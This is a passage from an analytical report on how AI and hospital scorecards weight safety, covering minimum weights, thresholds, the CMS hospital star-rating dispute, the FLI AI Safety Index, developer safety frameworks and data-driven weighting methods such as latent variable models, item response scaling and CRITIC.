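A higher minimum weight would help D, and the two systems tie when safety's weight reaches about 0.46. But to guarantee that no system that fails on safety, even one with perfect capability, could beat D, the publisher would have to give safety a weight of 0.7.

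The threshold removes C regardless of its capability. A cap on the total would keep C in the ranking, but how high it could finish would depend on the cap. With a cap of 70, C would still have led.

The geometric mean multiplies the results instead of adding them. Here it is capability^0.6 × safety^0.4, so a result of zero on either metric makes the total zero. Higher capability can still compensate for lower safety, but less easily when safety is already low. Under the weighted sum, one more point of capability makes up for a loss of 1.5 points of safety, while at C's results the geometric mean reduces that to about 0.6 points. If C's capability rose to 100, its geometric mean would be 69.3 and it would lead again. The geometric mean also needs positive numbers, so a publisher cannot apply it to z-scores.

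### What a lock is worth

The two-metric model from "How weights steer what developers work on" can show the benefits and drawbacks of a lock. As before, welfare is the value of real work minus all costs. Developers do four units of gaming for each unit of real work on a gameable safety metric, and no gaming on a sound one. Suppose commercial pressure keeps safety's weight at the minimum and capability gets the rest.

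| Safety's weight | Welfare if the metric is sound | Welfare if it is gameable | Chance of soundness needed to beat dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (metric dropped) | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.58 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | None |
| 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Any above zero |
| 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.42 | Above 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Above 50% |

A minimum of 0.4 is almost ideal for a sound metric and worse than nothing for a gameable one. If p is the chance that the metric is sound, the lock beats a process that would drop the metric when

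0.74p + 0.42(1 − p) > 0.50

which means p must exceed 25 per cent. A publisher under no pressure could raise the weight to 0.5 whenever the metric was sound, since a minimum allows this, but the break-even chance would fall only to 24 per cent.

The lock never beats a process that always finds the best weights, which yields 0.75 with a sound metric and 0.583 with a gameable one, but few publishers will find the best weights every time. At even odds that the metric is sound, the lock yields 0.58 on average and the perfect process 0.67. A process that found the best weights 48 per cent of the time, and otherwise dropped the metric, would match the lock. The case for a lock therefore assumes that whoever would set the weights without one would often choose badly.

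A publisher who doubts the safety test should lock a smaller weight for it. If the test is as likely to be gameable as not, the best locked weight is 0.25, which yields 0.625 on average. Even if the test is certain to be gameable, a minimum weight below one third is better than dropping the test.

In these figures, a unit of safety work is worth the same as a unit of capability work. If safety work is worth 1.2 times as much, the 0.4 lock does as well as dropping a gameable metric. If it is worth twice as much, the lock yields 0.82 with a gameable metric, close to the 0.83 that the best weights would yield. People who agree on how easily developers can game the test may therefore disagree about locks only because they value safety differently. The model leaves out the harm to buyers who rely on an inflated result. With the lock and a gameable metric, the published safety result is 2.0, but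 only 0.4 of that reflects real work.

### What a threshold is worth

Suppose capability has all the weight and the publisher lists only systems whose safety result is at least 0.5. In the model, a listing is worth 0.5 to the developer after subtracting the cost of its capability work. Reaching the threshold by real work costs 0.125, so the developer does it. Welfare is 0.875 if the metric is sound and 0.575 if it is gameable, compared with 0.74 and 0.42 under the lock.

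The threshold does better because the threat of exclusion motivates safety work without taking any weight from capability. But a developer who only has to reach a fixed result will use whichever mixture of real work and gaming takes the least effort. With the gameable metric, that mixture is one part real work to four parts gaming, so real safety work falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Under the lock, each extra point still earns a reward, so the developer adds gaming on top of its real work, which stays at 0.4. If safety work is worth twice as much as capability work, the lock does better than the threshold once developers can game the test, scoring 0.82 to the threshold's 0.675.

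A developer whose system has passed a threshold also gains nothing by improving it further, unless the metric has some weight as well. Thresholds also let a little luck make a large difference to the outcome. Suppose a safety test has 400 requests that a system should decline, and the system must decline at least 60 per cent of them to pass. A system that would decline 56 per cent of such requests in the long run has about a 6 per cent chance of passing. If its developer can submit ten versions, each tested on new requests, the chance that at least one passes is more than 40 per cent.

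*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for safety-critical uses: the lower end of the result's confidence interval must also clear the threshold. With 400 questions and a 95 per cent interval, a system would have to score about 65 per cent to show that its true score is at least 60. This protects the public from systems that pass by luck, but some systems whose true score is above 60 will fail, and more of them will fail when the test is small.

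### Who can undermine a lock

A publisher can keep safety's guaranteed weight and still make safety count for less. Suppose safety is guaranteed 40 per cent of the total score, all of it based on one demanding test. If the publisher adds three tests that nearly every system passes and weights all four equally, the demanding test falls to 10 per cent of the total. Changing the scoring scale can have a similar effect. A publisher that takes money from developers may find it hard to refuse them either change.

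Other people benefit from keeping a bad test. Developers who have learned to game it would lose their advantage if the publisher replaced it, and a company that sells training data for it would lose customers. Some people who care about safety may also defend the test, because they fear that if its weight is suspended during repairs, it will never be restored. That fear is reasonable if the rules do not say where the weight goes in the meantime.

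A lock on the weight for safety as a subject would stay in force when any one test was replaced. Suppose developers need a year to learn to game a new safety test. In the two-metric model, a three-year lock on one test yields 0.74 in the first year and 0.42 in each of the next two. The average is 0.53, which is barely better than having no safety metric. If the publisher must keep a weight of 0.4 on safety but replaces the test every year, it gets 0.74 each year. Annual replacement is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the difference of 0.21 a year.

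The rules must also specify what happens if nobody acts. If the lock lapses unless a board renews it, people who want less weight on safety only need to delay the vote. Delay also helps developers who game an old test if that test stays until the board removes it. A publisher can avoid both problems by giving every test a fixed end date and withholding the total score if no replacement is ready. The publisher loses readers when it withholds the total, so it has a reason to prepare the replacement in time.

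### Medicare's safety limit

Officials responsible for American hospital ratings have compared a larger safety weight with a cap and a penalty. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance programme for older Americans, gives hospitals between one and five stars. It averages the results within each of five groups of measures, whereas an earlier formula computed the weights within each group from the data. Safety, mortality, readmission and patient experience each count for 22 per cent of the total, and timely and effective care counts for 12 per cent. A few hospitals in the worst quarter for safety still received five stars.

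In October 2023 a panel of 24 experts discussed raising safety's weight to 30 per cent. CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2023) records that many members disliked the idea because safety would then count for more than mortality. Many thought the proposed weights arbitrary, and some doubted that new weights would change how hospitals behave. Supporters replied that a higher weight would reward hospitals with excellent safety results, whereas a cap or penalty would only punish those with poor results.

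Members who expressed a preference leaned slightly towards a cap or penalty. Opponents complained that it would punish hospitals twice, because a poor safety result had already lowered their rating. Others questioned why the limit should apply to the worst quarter and not the worst tenth, and wanted a statistical test to show that a hospital's safety was really worse than other hospitals'.

In 2024 CMS asked the public about three options, which HFMA's *CY 2025 OPPS ASC Proposed Rule Summary* (2024) sets out:

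- It could raise safety's weight to 30 per cent. Mortality, readmission and patient experience would each fall to 19.7 per cent, and timely and effective care to 10.8.
- It could take one star from every hospital in the worst quarter for safety.
- It could combine the 30 per cent weight with a maximum of four stars for those hospitals.

According to HFMA, CMS found that the higher weight alone would reduce the number of five-star hospitals with poor safety, but would also reduce the influence of the other groups. The two-metric model has the same trade-off, since a lock, unlike a threshold, takes weight from capability.

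CMS decided not to change the weights. Under the final rule of 21 November 2025, hospitals in the worst quarter for safety can receive at most four stars in 2026. From 2027, each of these hospitals will instead lose one star, although none can fall below one star. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS) and Ambulatory Surgical* (2025) explains that a five-star hospital will lose only one star under either version. Both versions apply only to hospitals with results on at least three safety measures. A hospital gains nothing by waiting for the cap to expire, because the rule that replaces it is stricter.

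The cap has had little effect on the ratings. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) reports that the cap lowered the ratings of 15 of 3,203 rated hospitals. TechTarget's *385 hospitals get top marks in CMS' 2026 Hospital Star Ratings drop* (2026) reports that 385 hospitals still received five stars, so the cap excluded about 4 per cent of would-be five-star hospitals. The reduction will affect far more hospitals. Using 2024 data, CMS estimated that the cap would have lowered 14 of 2,847 ratings and the reduction 459, or 16 per cent (figures from Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*).

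Under either version, a hospital in the worst quarter for safety can still get four stars if its other results are good enough, and so outrank a safer hospital with three. There is no evidence yet on whether the rule makes hospitals safer. The first ratings under the cap date from April 2026, and CMS calculated them from results that hospitals had already produced.

The limit is also relative, so if every hospital improved by the same amount, the same quarter would still be at the bottom. This keeps the threshold from becoming too easy as the field improves, which would be useful for AI tests that saturate quickly. But a hospital can lose a star without getting worse, and the association America's Essential Hospitals objected that blanket changes could hurt hospitals with many high-risk patients. Also, in an AI scorecard with nine companies, the worst quarter would contain only two, and one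 new entrant could change which two.

The three-measure requirement protects small hospitals, many of which treat too few patients to produce reliable results on every measure. In an AI scorecard, the same requirement would let a developer with two good safety results and one bad one avoid the limit by withholding the bad one.

### Thresholds and floors in AI evaluation

No AI scorecard is known to lock in a minimum weight for safety. The nearest equivalent is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems). It doesn't measure capability, so companies can offset weak safety practices only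 with stronger safety practices of another kind.

Seven experts grade the companies, each in the domains they know. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each expert decides which matter most. It averages the experts' grades into domain scores and then averages the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. Averaging by domain gives existential safety more weight than a plain average of indicators would. The domain has four of the 37 indicators (11 per cent) but counts for one sixth of the overall score, the same as information sharing, which has ten (27 per cent). The institute has kept its indicators largely stable between editions, but it does not promise to keep any domain's weight.

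The published method sets no minimum grade for any domain, so high grades in some domains can offset a failing grade in another. Meta received a D+ overall despite an F in existential safety. A company with an F in that domain and an A in the other five would average 3.33, a B+. If an F in existential safety capped the overall grade at D, only Meta's grade would change, since the other five companies with an F there already had a D- or worse. If an F there meant an overall F, six of the nine companies would fail instead of three.

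Developers' own safety frameworks do contain thresholds, but these work in the opposite direction from minimum scores, because a higher result on a test of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, triggers extra safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Nine defined capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. OpenAI's framework, for example, required safeguards before release at its "High" level and during development at its "Critical" level, and good results on other tests could not offset reaching either level.

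Developers set these thresholds and can change them, and all twelve frameworks described how they might change. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached the limits. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A developer may do this in good faith, since pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. But a threshold that developers can relax as their models approach it offers little of the protection that a fixed threshold is meant to provide.

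Vague wording has a similar effect without any change to the text. Microsoft used qualitative thresholds in its framework, arguing that they allowed flexibility while understanding of the risks was still developing. Two people can read a phrase like "meaningful uplift to an expert" differently, and the developer usually decides which reading applies. The Future of Life Institute advised several companies to make their thresholds measurable.

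California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. This does more to ensure that thresholds exist than to fix where they are set. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect. According to METR, its signatories must define measurable levels for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest level, the developer must add another, so the scale cannot run out as a saturated benchmark does.

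Under Saparning's proposal, regulators' policies, rather than developers, would set the thresholds for approving AI systems. Each planned use of a system gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system gets approval only if it meets the threshold for all five, so a high alignment score cannot make up for a missing shutdown mechanism. Policies for low-risk administrative uses could allow a weighted sum instead. Saparning also requires certain kinds of evidence before scoring begins, which would stop a developer from withholding a bad result.

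The scheme is an untested design, and some details need work. For example, Saparning defines the risk result as the expected probability and severity of harm, but a rule that approves systems with high results only makes sense if a high number means low risk. Who chooses the thresholds is a harder question, because a regulator under pressure could lower one from 80 to 60 as easily as a publisher could reduce a weight, though the proposal requires a record of every version of a policy.

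Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents the AI Pluralism Index, which assesses how far the people affected by AI can influence it. The index averages four equally weighted areas: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. For purchasing decisions and safety-critical uses, Mushkani also recommends minimum scores overall and in each area, and a minimum share of indicators with public evidence. In these cases, missing evidence counts as zero, so a company cannot benefit from withholding it.

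Mushkani does not name the minimum levels, and the pilot results show how hard it would be to choose them. OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32 out of 1, so a buyer who set a minimum of 0.33 would have had to reject every supplier. OpenAI's score was based on evidence for about 40 per cent of the indicators, and it would have been lower if missing evidence had counted as zero.

### When a safety test follows capability

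A minimum weight or pass/fail threshold for safety does not determine which tests count as safety tests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used standard benchmarks to compute a general capability score for dozens of language models, then checked how closely safety benchmark results tracked it. Many tracked it closely and also rose with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice named in the title. They proposed that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

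Locking the weight of a safety test has little effect if the test correlates strongly with capability. Suppose capability has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.4, with both standardised. If the two are independent, safety accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in total score. If they correlate at 0.9, the part of the safety result that capability doesn't predict accounts for only 3 per cent, and the ranking is almost the same as one based on capability alone.

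Such a test may still measure a real difference in safety. A model needs some skill to recognise a disguised request for a weapon, so more capable models might be safer in this respect. But the developer would have earned those points anyway by improving capability, so the lock adds little reason to do safety work beyond what capability research already includes.

The ten models in *EvalSafetyGap* are similar in capability but not in safety, which suggests that the correlations Ren and colleagues found may not hold for today's models. A publisher would have to recompute the correlation for each edition, preferably among models of similar size. On some safety tests, more capable models score worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 could produce harmful weapon designs that the much older GPT-2 could not. A high weight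 on such a test could reward a developer for building a weak model.

A safety test can be independent of capability and still give poor protection. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only known risks, for example with fixed sets of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers can prepare for these tests. Only two benchmarks tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The measures were also crude, with 79 per cent of the benchmarks reporting mainly or only a pass/fail rate and just 36 distinguishing between more and less severe harm.

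If a safety test ignores severity, a system can offset dangerous failures by declining milder requests. Suppose two systems each decline 95 of 100 harmful requests. The first fails on five requests for insults and the second on five requests for help with a biological weapon. Both score 95 and would pass a threshold of 90. How often people make each kind of request also matters. Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of real use and found that systems with similar benchmark results could differ tenfold in implied risk.

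A publisher could respond by setting a separate threshold for each severe kind of harm, as Saparning's rule does for its five dimensions. But more thresholds mean more chances to fail by bad luck. A system with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. The publisher can reduce this problem by using longer tests, which cost more, or by letting developers try again, which gives unsafe systems more chances to pass by luck.

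## Weights computed from the data

A publisher can use a formula to compute the weights from the systems' results, which avoids arguments over whether safety should count for 30 or 40 per cent of the score. The weights also update automatically when the publisher adds or removes a test. CMS used such a formula for its hospital star ratings from 2016 and dropped it in 2021, after a dispute exposed its main weakness. Computed weights are also less objective than they look, because each formula gives weight to something different. From the same results, one well-known method can give a safety test no weight while another gives it almost half of the total.

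### Latent variable models

A latent variable model assumes that a single hidden quality drives the results on every metric in a group. Adelman (2020), in *An Efficient Frontier Approach to Scoring and Ranking Hospital Performance*, sets out the version that CMS used. For each metric i,

result on metric i = νi + δi·f + εi

Here f is each hospital's hidden quality, νi is the average result on metric i, and εi is luck or anything else peculiar to that metric. δi is the metric's loading, which equals its correlation with f when the results are standardised. Nobody can observe f, so the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among the metrics, then estimates each hospital's f from its results.

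In the simplest case, with standardised results and equally precise data from every hospital, a metric's weight in that estimate is proportional to

δi / (1 − δi²)

A metric with a loading of 0.9 gets about 23 times the weight of a metric with a loading of 0.2. Metrics that rise and fall with the others get high weights, while a metric that moves independently gets almost no weight. This makes sense if the metrics are several noisy measurements of the same thing, but if they measure different things, the weights can change abruptly.

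Adelman demonstrates the jump with four metrics. A and B correlate at 0.49, C and D correlate at 0.51, and the two pairs are unrelated. One hidden quality cannot explain both correlations, so the model fits the stronger one and puts all the weight on C and D. If the two correlations swap, all the weight moves to A and B. Under the original weights, a hospital that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on C and D and 0.5 below average on A and B has an estimated quality of about 1.4. By the next release, it has improved to 1.7 on C and D and to 0 on A and B, but the correlations have swapped. Its estimated quality is now zero, even though it has improved relative to the average on all four metrics.

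Metrics can also receive zero weight when every correlation is positive. If A correlates at 0.5 with both B and C, while B and C correlate at 0.2 with each other, the model assigns all the weight to A.

### The dispute over the hospital ratings

CMS published its first star ratings in July 2016. It fixed the weights of seven groups of measures in advance: 22 per cent each for mortality, safety, readmission and patient experience, and 4 per cent each for three groups that described how hospitals delivered care. Within each group, a latent variable model computed new weights for the measures at every release. The designers chose this model so they could add and remove measures without setting weights by hand.

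Six of the eight measures in the safety group counted particular infections, and one covered complications after hip and knee replacements. The eighth, PSI-90, was itself a composite of complications and accidents such as falls, pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery. YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale centre that developed the ratings for CMS, reported in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019) that PSI-90 had historically had a loading above 0.90 and that no other measure had exceeded 0.20. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago calculated that a single measure made up about 98 per cent of the safety score in each release, according to the trade publication McKnight's.

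In May 2018 CMS showed hospitals the ratings it planned to publish in July. Rush had fallen from five stars to three, even though it had improved on many measures. Its analysts found that the weight in the safety group had moved from PSI-90 to hip and knee complications, which affect far fewer patients. Rush said that CMS had been miscalculating the ratings since 2016, while a CMS spokesperson told Hospital Peer Review that no analysis had demonstrated any miscalculation. CMS may well have been right in the narrow sense that its software did what its designers intended. Rush's complaint was really about the design. (Hospital Peer Review dates the shift to the December 2017 release, but Adelman places it in July 2018, and YNHHSC/CORE found an unusually low correlation between the safety scores of those two releases.)

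Between the two releases, CMS had kept the rating formula the same but updated PSI-90. It had adopted a new system of diagnosis codes, replaced 15 months of data with 21 months of entirely new data, and given the components new weights. These updates changed how PSI-90 correlated with the other safety measures, so the model computed different loadings. In Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings*, Adelman compares this to a teacher who announces how much each quiz and paper counts only at the end of term, after seeing how the students did. The safety group's weight was fixed at 22 per cent, but this did not protect hospitals because the loadings changed within the group.

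CMS withheld the July ratings while it investigated. YNHHSC/CORE checked whether one hidden quality dominated a group of measures by comparing the variation captured by the strongest factor with that captured by the second strongest. The ratio was more than 9 for mortality but only 2.3 for safety, below the guideline of 3. Mortality loadings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.75, and none had moved by more than 0.05 between releases. The same method that was steady for mortality was thus erratic for safety, whose measures lacked a common cause.

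Regrouping the safety measures did not solve the problem. In one trial, YNHHSC/CORE split the group into medical and surgical safety and replaced PSI-90 with its ten components. Across three successive datasets, the loading of the hip and knee measure went from 0.42 to 0.98, then to 0.43. CMS's expert panel generally opposed the regrouping.

CMS published new ratings in February 2019 with two technical changes. It weighted the infection measures by patient volume, and it removed any measure with a significantly negative loading, because a hospital could in theory lose points for doing well on such a measure. PSI-90 dominated the safety group again, and Rush received four stars. Adelman argues that neither change would prevent another jump. Rush's rating had gone from five to three to four in little more than a year, and hospital managers could not tell from it where to focus.

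### Simple averages from 2021

For the 2021 ratings, CMS replaced the latent variable model with simple averages. It did so because the old model was hard to understand and its loadings were unpredictable, according to *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating Methodology for Public Release in CY 2021* (2021), a presentation by the AAMC, the association of American medical schools and teaching hospitals. CMS merged the three small groups into one with a weight of 12 per cent and left the other group weights unchanged. It also wrote the ratings into federal regulation, which makes the method harder to change quietly.

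The critics had an interest in the outcome. The AAMC had worked with Rush on its analysis and calculated that 84 of its members (37 per cent) would gain stars compared with January 2020, while 23 (10 per cent) would lose them. Some of these changes may reflect newer data rather than the new formula.

Fixing the weights did not make the ratings stable. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) reports that when consultants applied the new formula to the 2020 and 2021 data, 60 per cent of hospitals kept the same rating and 36 per cent moved by one star. The association, which lobbies for hospitals, gives no matching figure for the old formula, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the new formula improved stability.

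The weights are also fixed only for hospitals that report results in every group. If a hospital has results for neither safety nor patient experience, CMS spreads their combined 44 per cent over the other groups, which raises mortality's weight from 22 to 39 per cent. About a quarter of hospitals lacked results in at least one group in 2021.

Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2022), in *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification*, tested how much the 2021 ratings depended on choices that CMS could reasonably have made differently. They recalculated the ratings of 3,339 hospitals under three alternatives, then varied all three together in 10,000 simulations.

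| Change to the 2021 formula | Hospitals whose stars change | Average change in rank (percentile points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for the groups | 24.5% | 2.6 |
| Groups formed from measures that correlate | 31.9% | 6.6 |
| A different scale for each measure | 55.4% | 15.4 |
| All three varied together | 51.8% | 15.0 |

The scale mattered most. Patients spent an average of 151 minutes in a hospital's emergency department. CMS standardises the results to measure how each hospital compares with the rest, so a hospital with that time gets a middling score of zero. Barclay and colleagues instead measured whether a hospital was good by scoring its time against an outside standard. Anything below 120 minutes earned full marks, and 151 minutes earned 99 out of 100.

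Giving the groups equal weights moved hospitals by fewer than three percentile points on average, but a quarter of them changed star rating because many were close to a boundary between ratings. Larger changes were less common. In the simulations, an average of 39 per cent of five-star hospitals lost their fifth star, but 79 per cent of hospitals with four or five stars kept at least four. A patient can therefore put some trust in the difference between five stars and two, but very little in the difference between five and four.

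Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, replaced the official weights for the 45 measures with 100,000 random sets and recorded how often each of 2,700 hospitals finished in the top tenth. Of the 335 hospitals with five stars, 61.8 per cent finished there in at least half of the draws. Of all hospitals, 47.7 per cent finished there at least once. The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because one success in 100,000 draws may take a very strange set of weights. But no hospital was in the top tenth on even half of the individual measures, so almost every claim to excellence depends to some extent on the weights.

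Pollock and colleagues' simulation also differs from the official formula by drawing a weight for each measure instead of each group, so a group with many measures tended to count for more than its official share. Some five-star hospitals may have dropped out for that reason and not because their lead was fragile.

Few designers of health scores publish thorough checks of this kind. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement* (McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 325 publications that developed a composite measure of health care, and gave only 64 of them full marks for uncertainty analysis.

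The hospital case provides good evidence about predictability but almost none about gaming. Since 2021, a hospital has been able to estimate how much a gain on each measure would add to its score before paying for the improvement, which was impossible while the loadings changed with every release. The shift in 2018 was caused by data updates, not manipulation by hospitals. The later studies recalculated ratings from existing results, so hospital behavior was the same under every formula tested. None of them checked whether hospitals treated patients better, or merely reported better numbers, once the weights were known in advance. CMS later limited the stars for hospitals with poor safety results because high scores in other measure groups could offset low safety scores, which simple averages still allow.

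### Item response scaling

AI evaluators have an additional problem, because few models have taken all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by borrowing a method from education, item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and now adds Bayesian methods to express the uncertainty. The underlying formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is

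expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−αb·(Cm − Db)))

Cm is the model's capability, Db is the benchmark's difficulty, and αb is a slope that measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 2.5 should score 82 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. The software finds the capability and difficulty values that together best fit the actual scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

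Some benchmarks influence a model's estimate more than others, even though the index has no list of weights. In the paper's version, which minimises the squared gaps between actual and expected scores, a benchmark's influence is proportional to α·p·(1 − p), where α is the benchmark's slope and p is the model's expected score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which a model should score 50 per cent has about five times the influence of one on which it should score 95 per cent. A saturated test therefore has little influence on the estimates for strong models but still helps to rank weak ones, so nobody has to decide when to retire it.

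This method also removes one incentive for selective reporting. With a plain average, a developer can gain by skipping a hard test. Here the expected score already accounts for the test's difficulty. But a developer still gains by withholding a result that is worse than the model's other results would predict.

The choice of benchmarks has little effect on the overall trend. Dropping benchmarks at random and refitting the model 100 times gave a median estimate of 0.54 units a year for progress at the frontier, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The index is more vulnerable to how people divide questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, its questions in effect count twice.

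A single capability number also hides specialisation. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. A forum post, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, addresses such patterns by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one. A publisher who did the same would again have to choose how much weight to give each ability.

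### A statistical test for gaming

The researchers also used the formula to look for gaming. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers had probably optimised for than on others, and the difference was not statistically significant. How reassuring this result is depends on the study's design.

The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a result on it. They kept only benchmarks created since 2024, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported benchmarks that covered the most models. The two sets had to share one benchmark as an anchor to put their capability estimates on the same scale, so the researchers repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the gaps.

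Next they split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Depending on the anchor, between 10 and 37 per cent of the random splits gave a gap at least as large as the real one. The average was 22 per cent, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

This null result is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. A developer can report a benchmark without training for it, or train for one without reporting it, so both sets probably include some benchmarks that developers trained for and some that they didn't. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Gaming that raised scores on both sets would cancel out in the comparison, and averaging over many models could hide heavy gaming by one developer. The result is still evidence against large, general inflation of scores on the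 benchmarks that developers advertise, at least among the models and tests studied.

### CRITIC weights and the Benchmark Health Index

CRITIC, short for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation", is almost the reverse of a latent variable model. It rewards metrics that spread systems out and that disagree with the other metrics. In its standard form,

importance of metric j = σj × the sum over all other metrics k of (1 − ρjk)

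As before, σ is a standard deviation (here on a common scale) and ρ is a correlation. Each metric's weight is its importance divided by the total importance of all the metrics.

Suppose capability and usage correlate at 0.8, safety is uncorrelated with both, and all three have the same spread. The importance of capability and of usage is then proportional to 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and that of safety to 1 + 1 = 2. The weights are therefore 27 per cent each for capability and usage, and 45 per cent for safety. A latent variable model fitted to the same correlations would give safety no weight, because safety shares no variation with the other two.

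Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, use CRITIC to score benchmarks instead of models. A scorecard's publisher could consult such an index when deciding which tests to keep. They collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and scored 158 benchmarks on three dimensions:

- Discrimination measures how well a benchmark separates models. It combines the spread of the middle 80 per cent of scores with the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 per cent of the observed range.
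- Anti-saturation measures how much room for improvement remains, with 80 per cent of the weight on current scores and 20 per cent on a projection that extends the recent trend by 30 days.
- Impact measures how many models report the benchmark, with more capable models counting for more.

CRITIC gave these dimensions weights of 32.6, 35.7 and 31.6 per cent. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, came first with a score of 0.68. GSM8K, the school mathematics test that Hugging Face had already dropped, came 140th with 0.22. The computed weights are so close to a third each that they hardly matter. With equal weights, Humanity's Last Exam would score 0.69. Zhu and colleagues chose the three dimensions and the 80/20 split themselves, although they describe the framework as purely data-driven. These choices shape the ranking more than CRITIC does.

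None of the three dimensions measures whether a benchmark's questions are correct or worth asking. Although only six models had reported scores on ZeroBench, it ranked seventh, largely because even strong models fail most of it. Those failures may mean that the test is good and hard, but a faulty answer key could produce just as much apparent room for improvement.

### Benefit of the doubt

The methods above compute one set of weights or one scale for everybody. "Benefit of the doubt" weighting gives each system its own weights, chosen to make it look as good as possible:

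score of a system = the highest total it can reach with weights of zero or more that give no system a total above 1

Suppose system A scores 0.9 on capability and 0.3 on safety, and system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A does best with all its weight on capability. A weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 gives A a perfect 1.00 and B only 0.67. B can likewise get a perfect 1.00 by putting all its weight on safety. The two systems then tie for the top score, and A's poor safety result does not lower its score.

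Now suppose the publisher requires safety to supply at least 40 per cent of a system's score. Because A's safety result is so low, it can meet this requirement only with a high safety weight. Its best weights are 0.45 on capability and 0.91 on safety. Capability contributes 0.41 and safety 0.27, for a total of 0.68. A cannot raise both weights further, because B already scores 1.00 with them. B still scores 1.00 with its own weights, so the requirement separates the two systems.

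The effect of such a requirement depends heavily on the minimum chosen and on whether it applies to safety's weight or to its contribution to the score. If safety had to supply only a sixth of the score, A would keep its perfect 1.00. If the publisher instead required safety to have at least 40 per cent of the weight, A could use weights in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. Its total would then be 0.66 against B's 0.68, giving A a score of 0.66/0.68 = 0.97. Requiring safety to contribute at least 40 per cent of the score, by contrast, lowers A's score by almost a third.

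Adelman proposed a more elaborate version for hospitals. He proves that, without extra constraints, a hospital that beats all others on a single measure counts as fully efficient, even if it is the worst on everything else. He therefore keeps CMS's fixed weights for the groups of measures and requires measures that affect more patients to count for more. Under reasonable conditions, his method then guarantees that a hospital's score rises if it improves on every measure relative to all other hospitals. The latent variable model could not guarantee this. CMS instead chose simple averages, which are easier to explain.

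The unconstrained version is a poor choice for a publisher worried about gaming, because a developer needs to rig only one test and can pick the easiest one to rig. The method also moves weight onto whatever measures a developer reports, so a developer could gain by withholding a bad result.

### How developers can move the weights

Developers who train for a test can change both its scores and its correlations with other tests. If a formula computes the weights from those correlations, gaming a test can raise its weight.

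A latent variable model might be fitted to two reasoning tests that correlate at 0.5 and two safety tests that correlate at 0.4, with no correlation between the pairs. It would give all the weight to the reasoning tests. If some developers then train their systems on leaked prompts from both safety tests and others don't, the systems trained on the prompts score higher on both, which might raise the correlation between the safety tests to 0.6. All the weight would then move to the safety tests, even though their results have become less trustworthy. The effect depends on developers behaving differently, because the correlation would not change if every system gained the same number of points.

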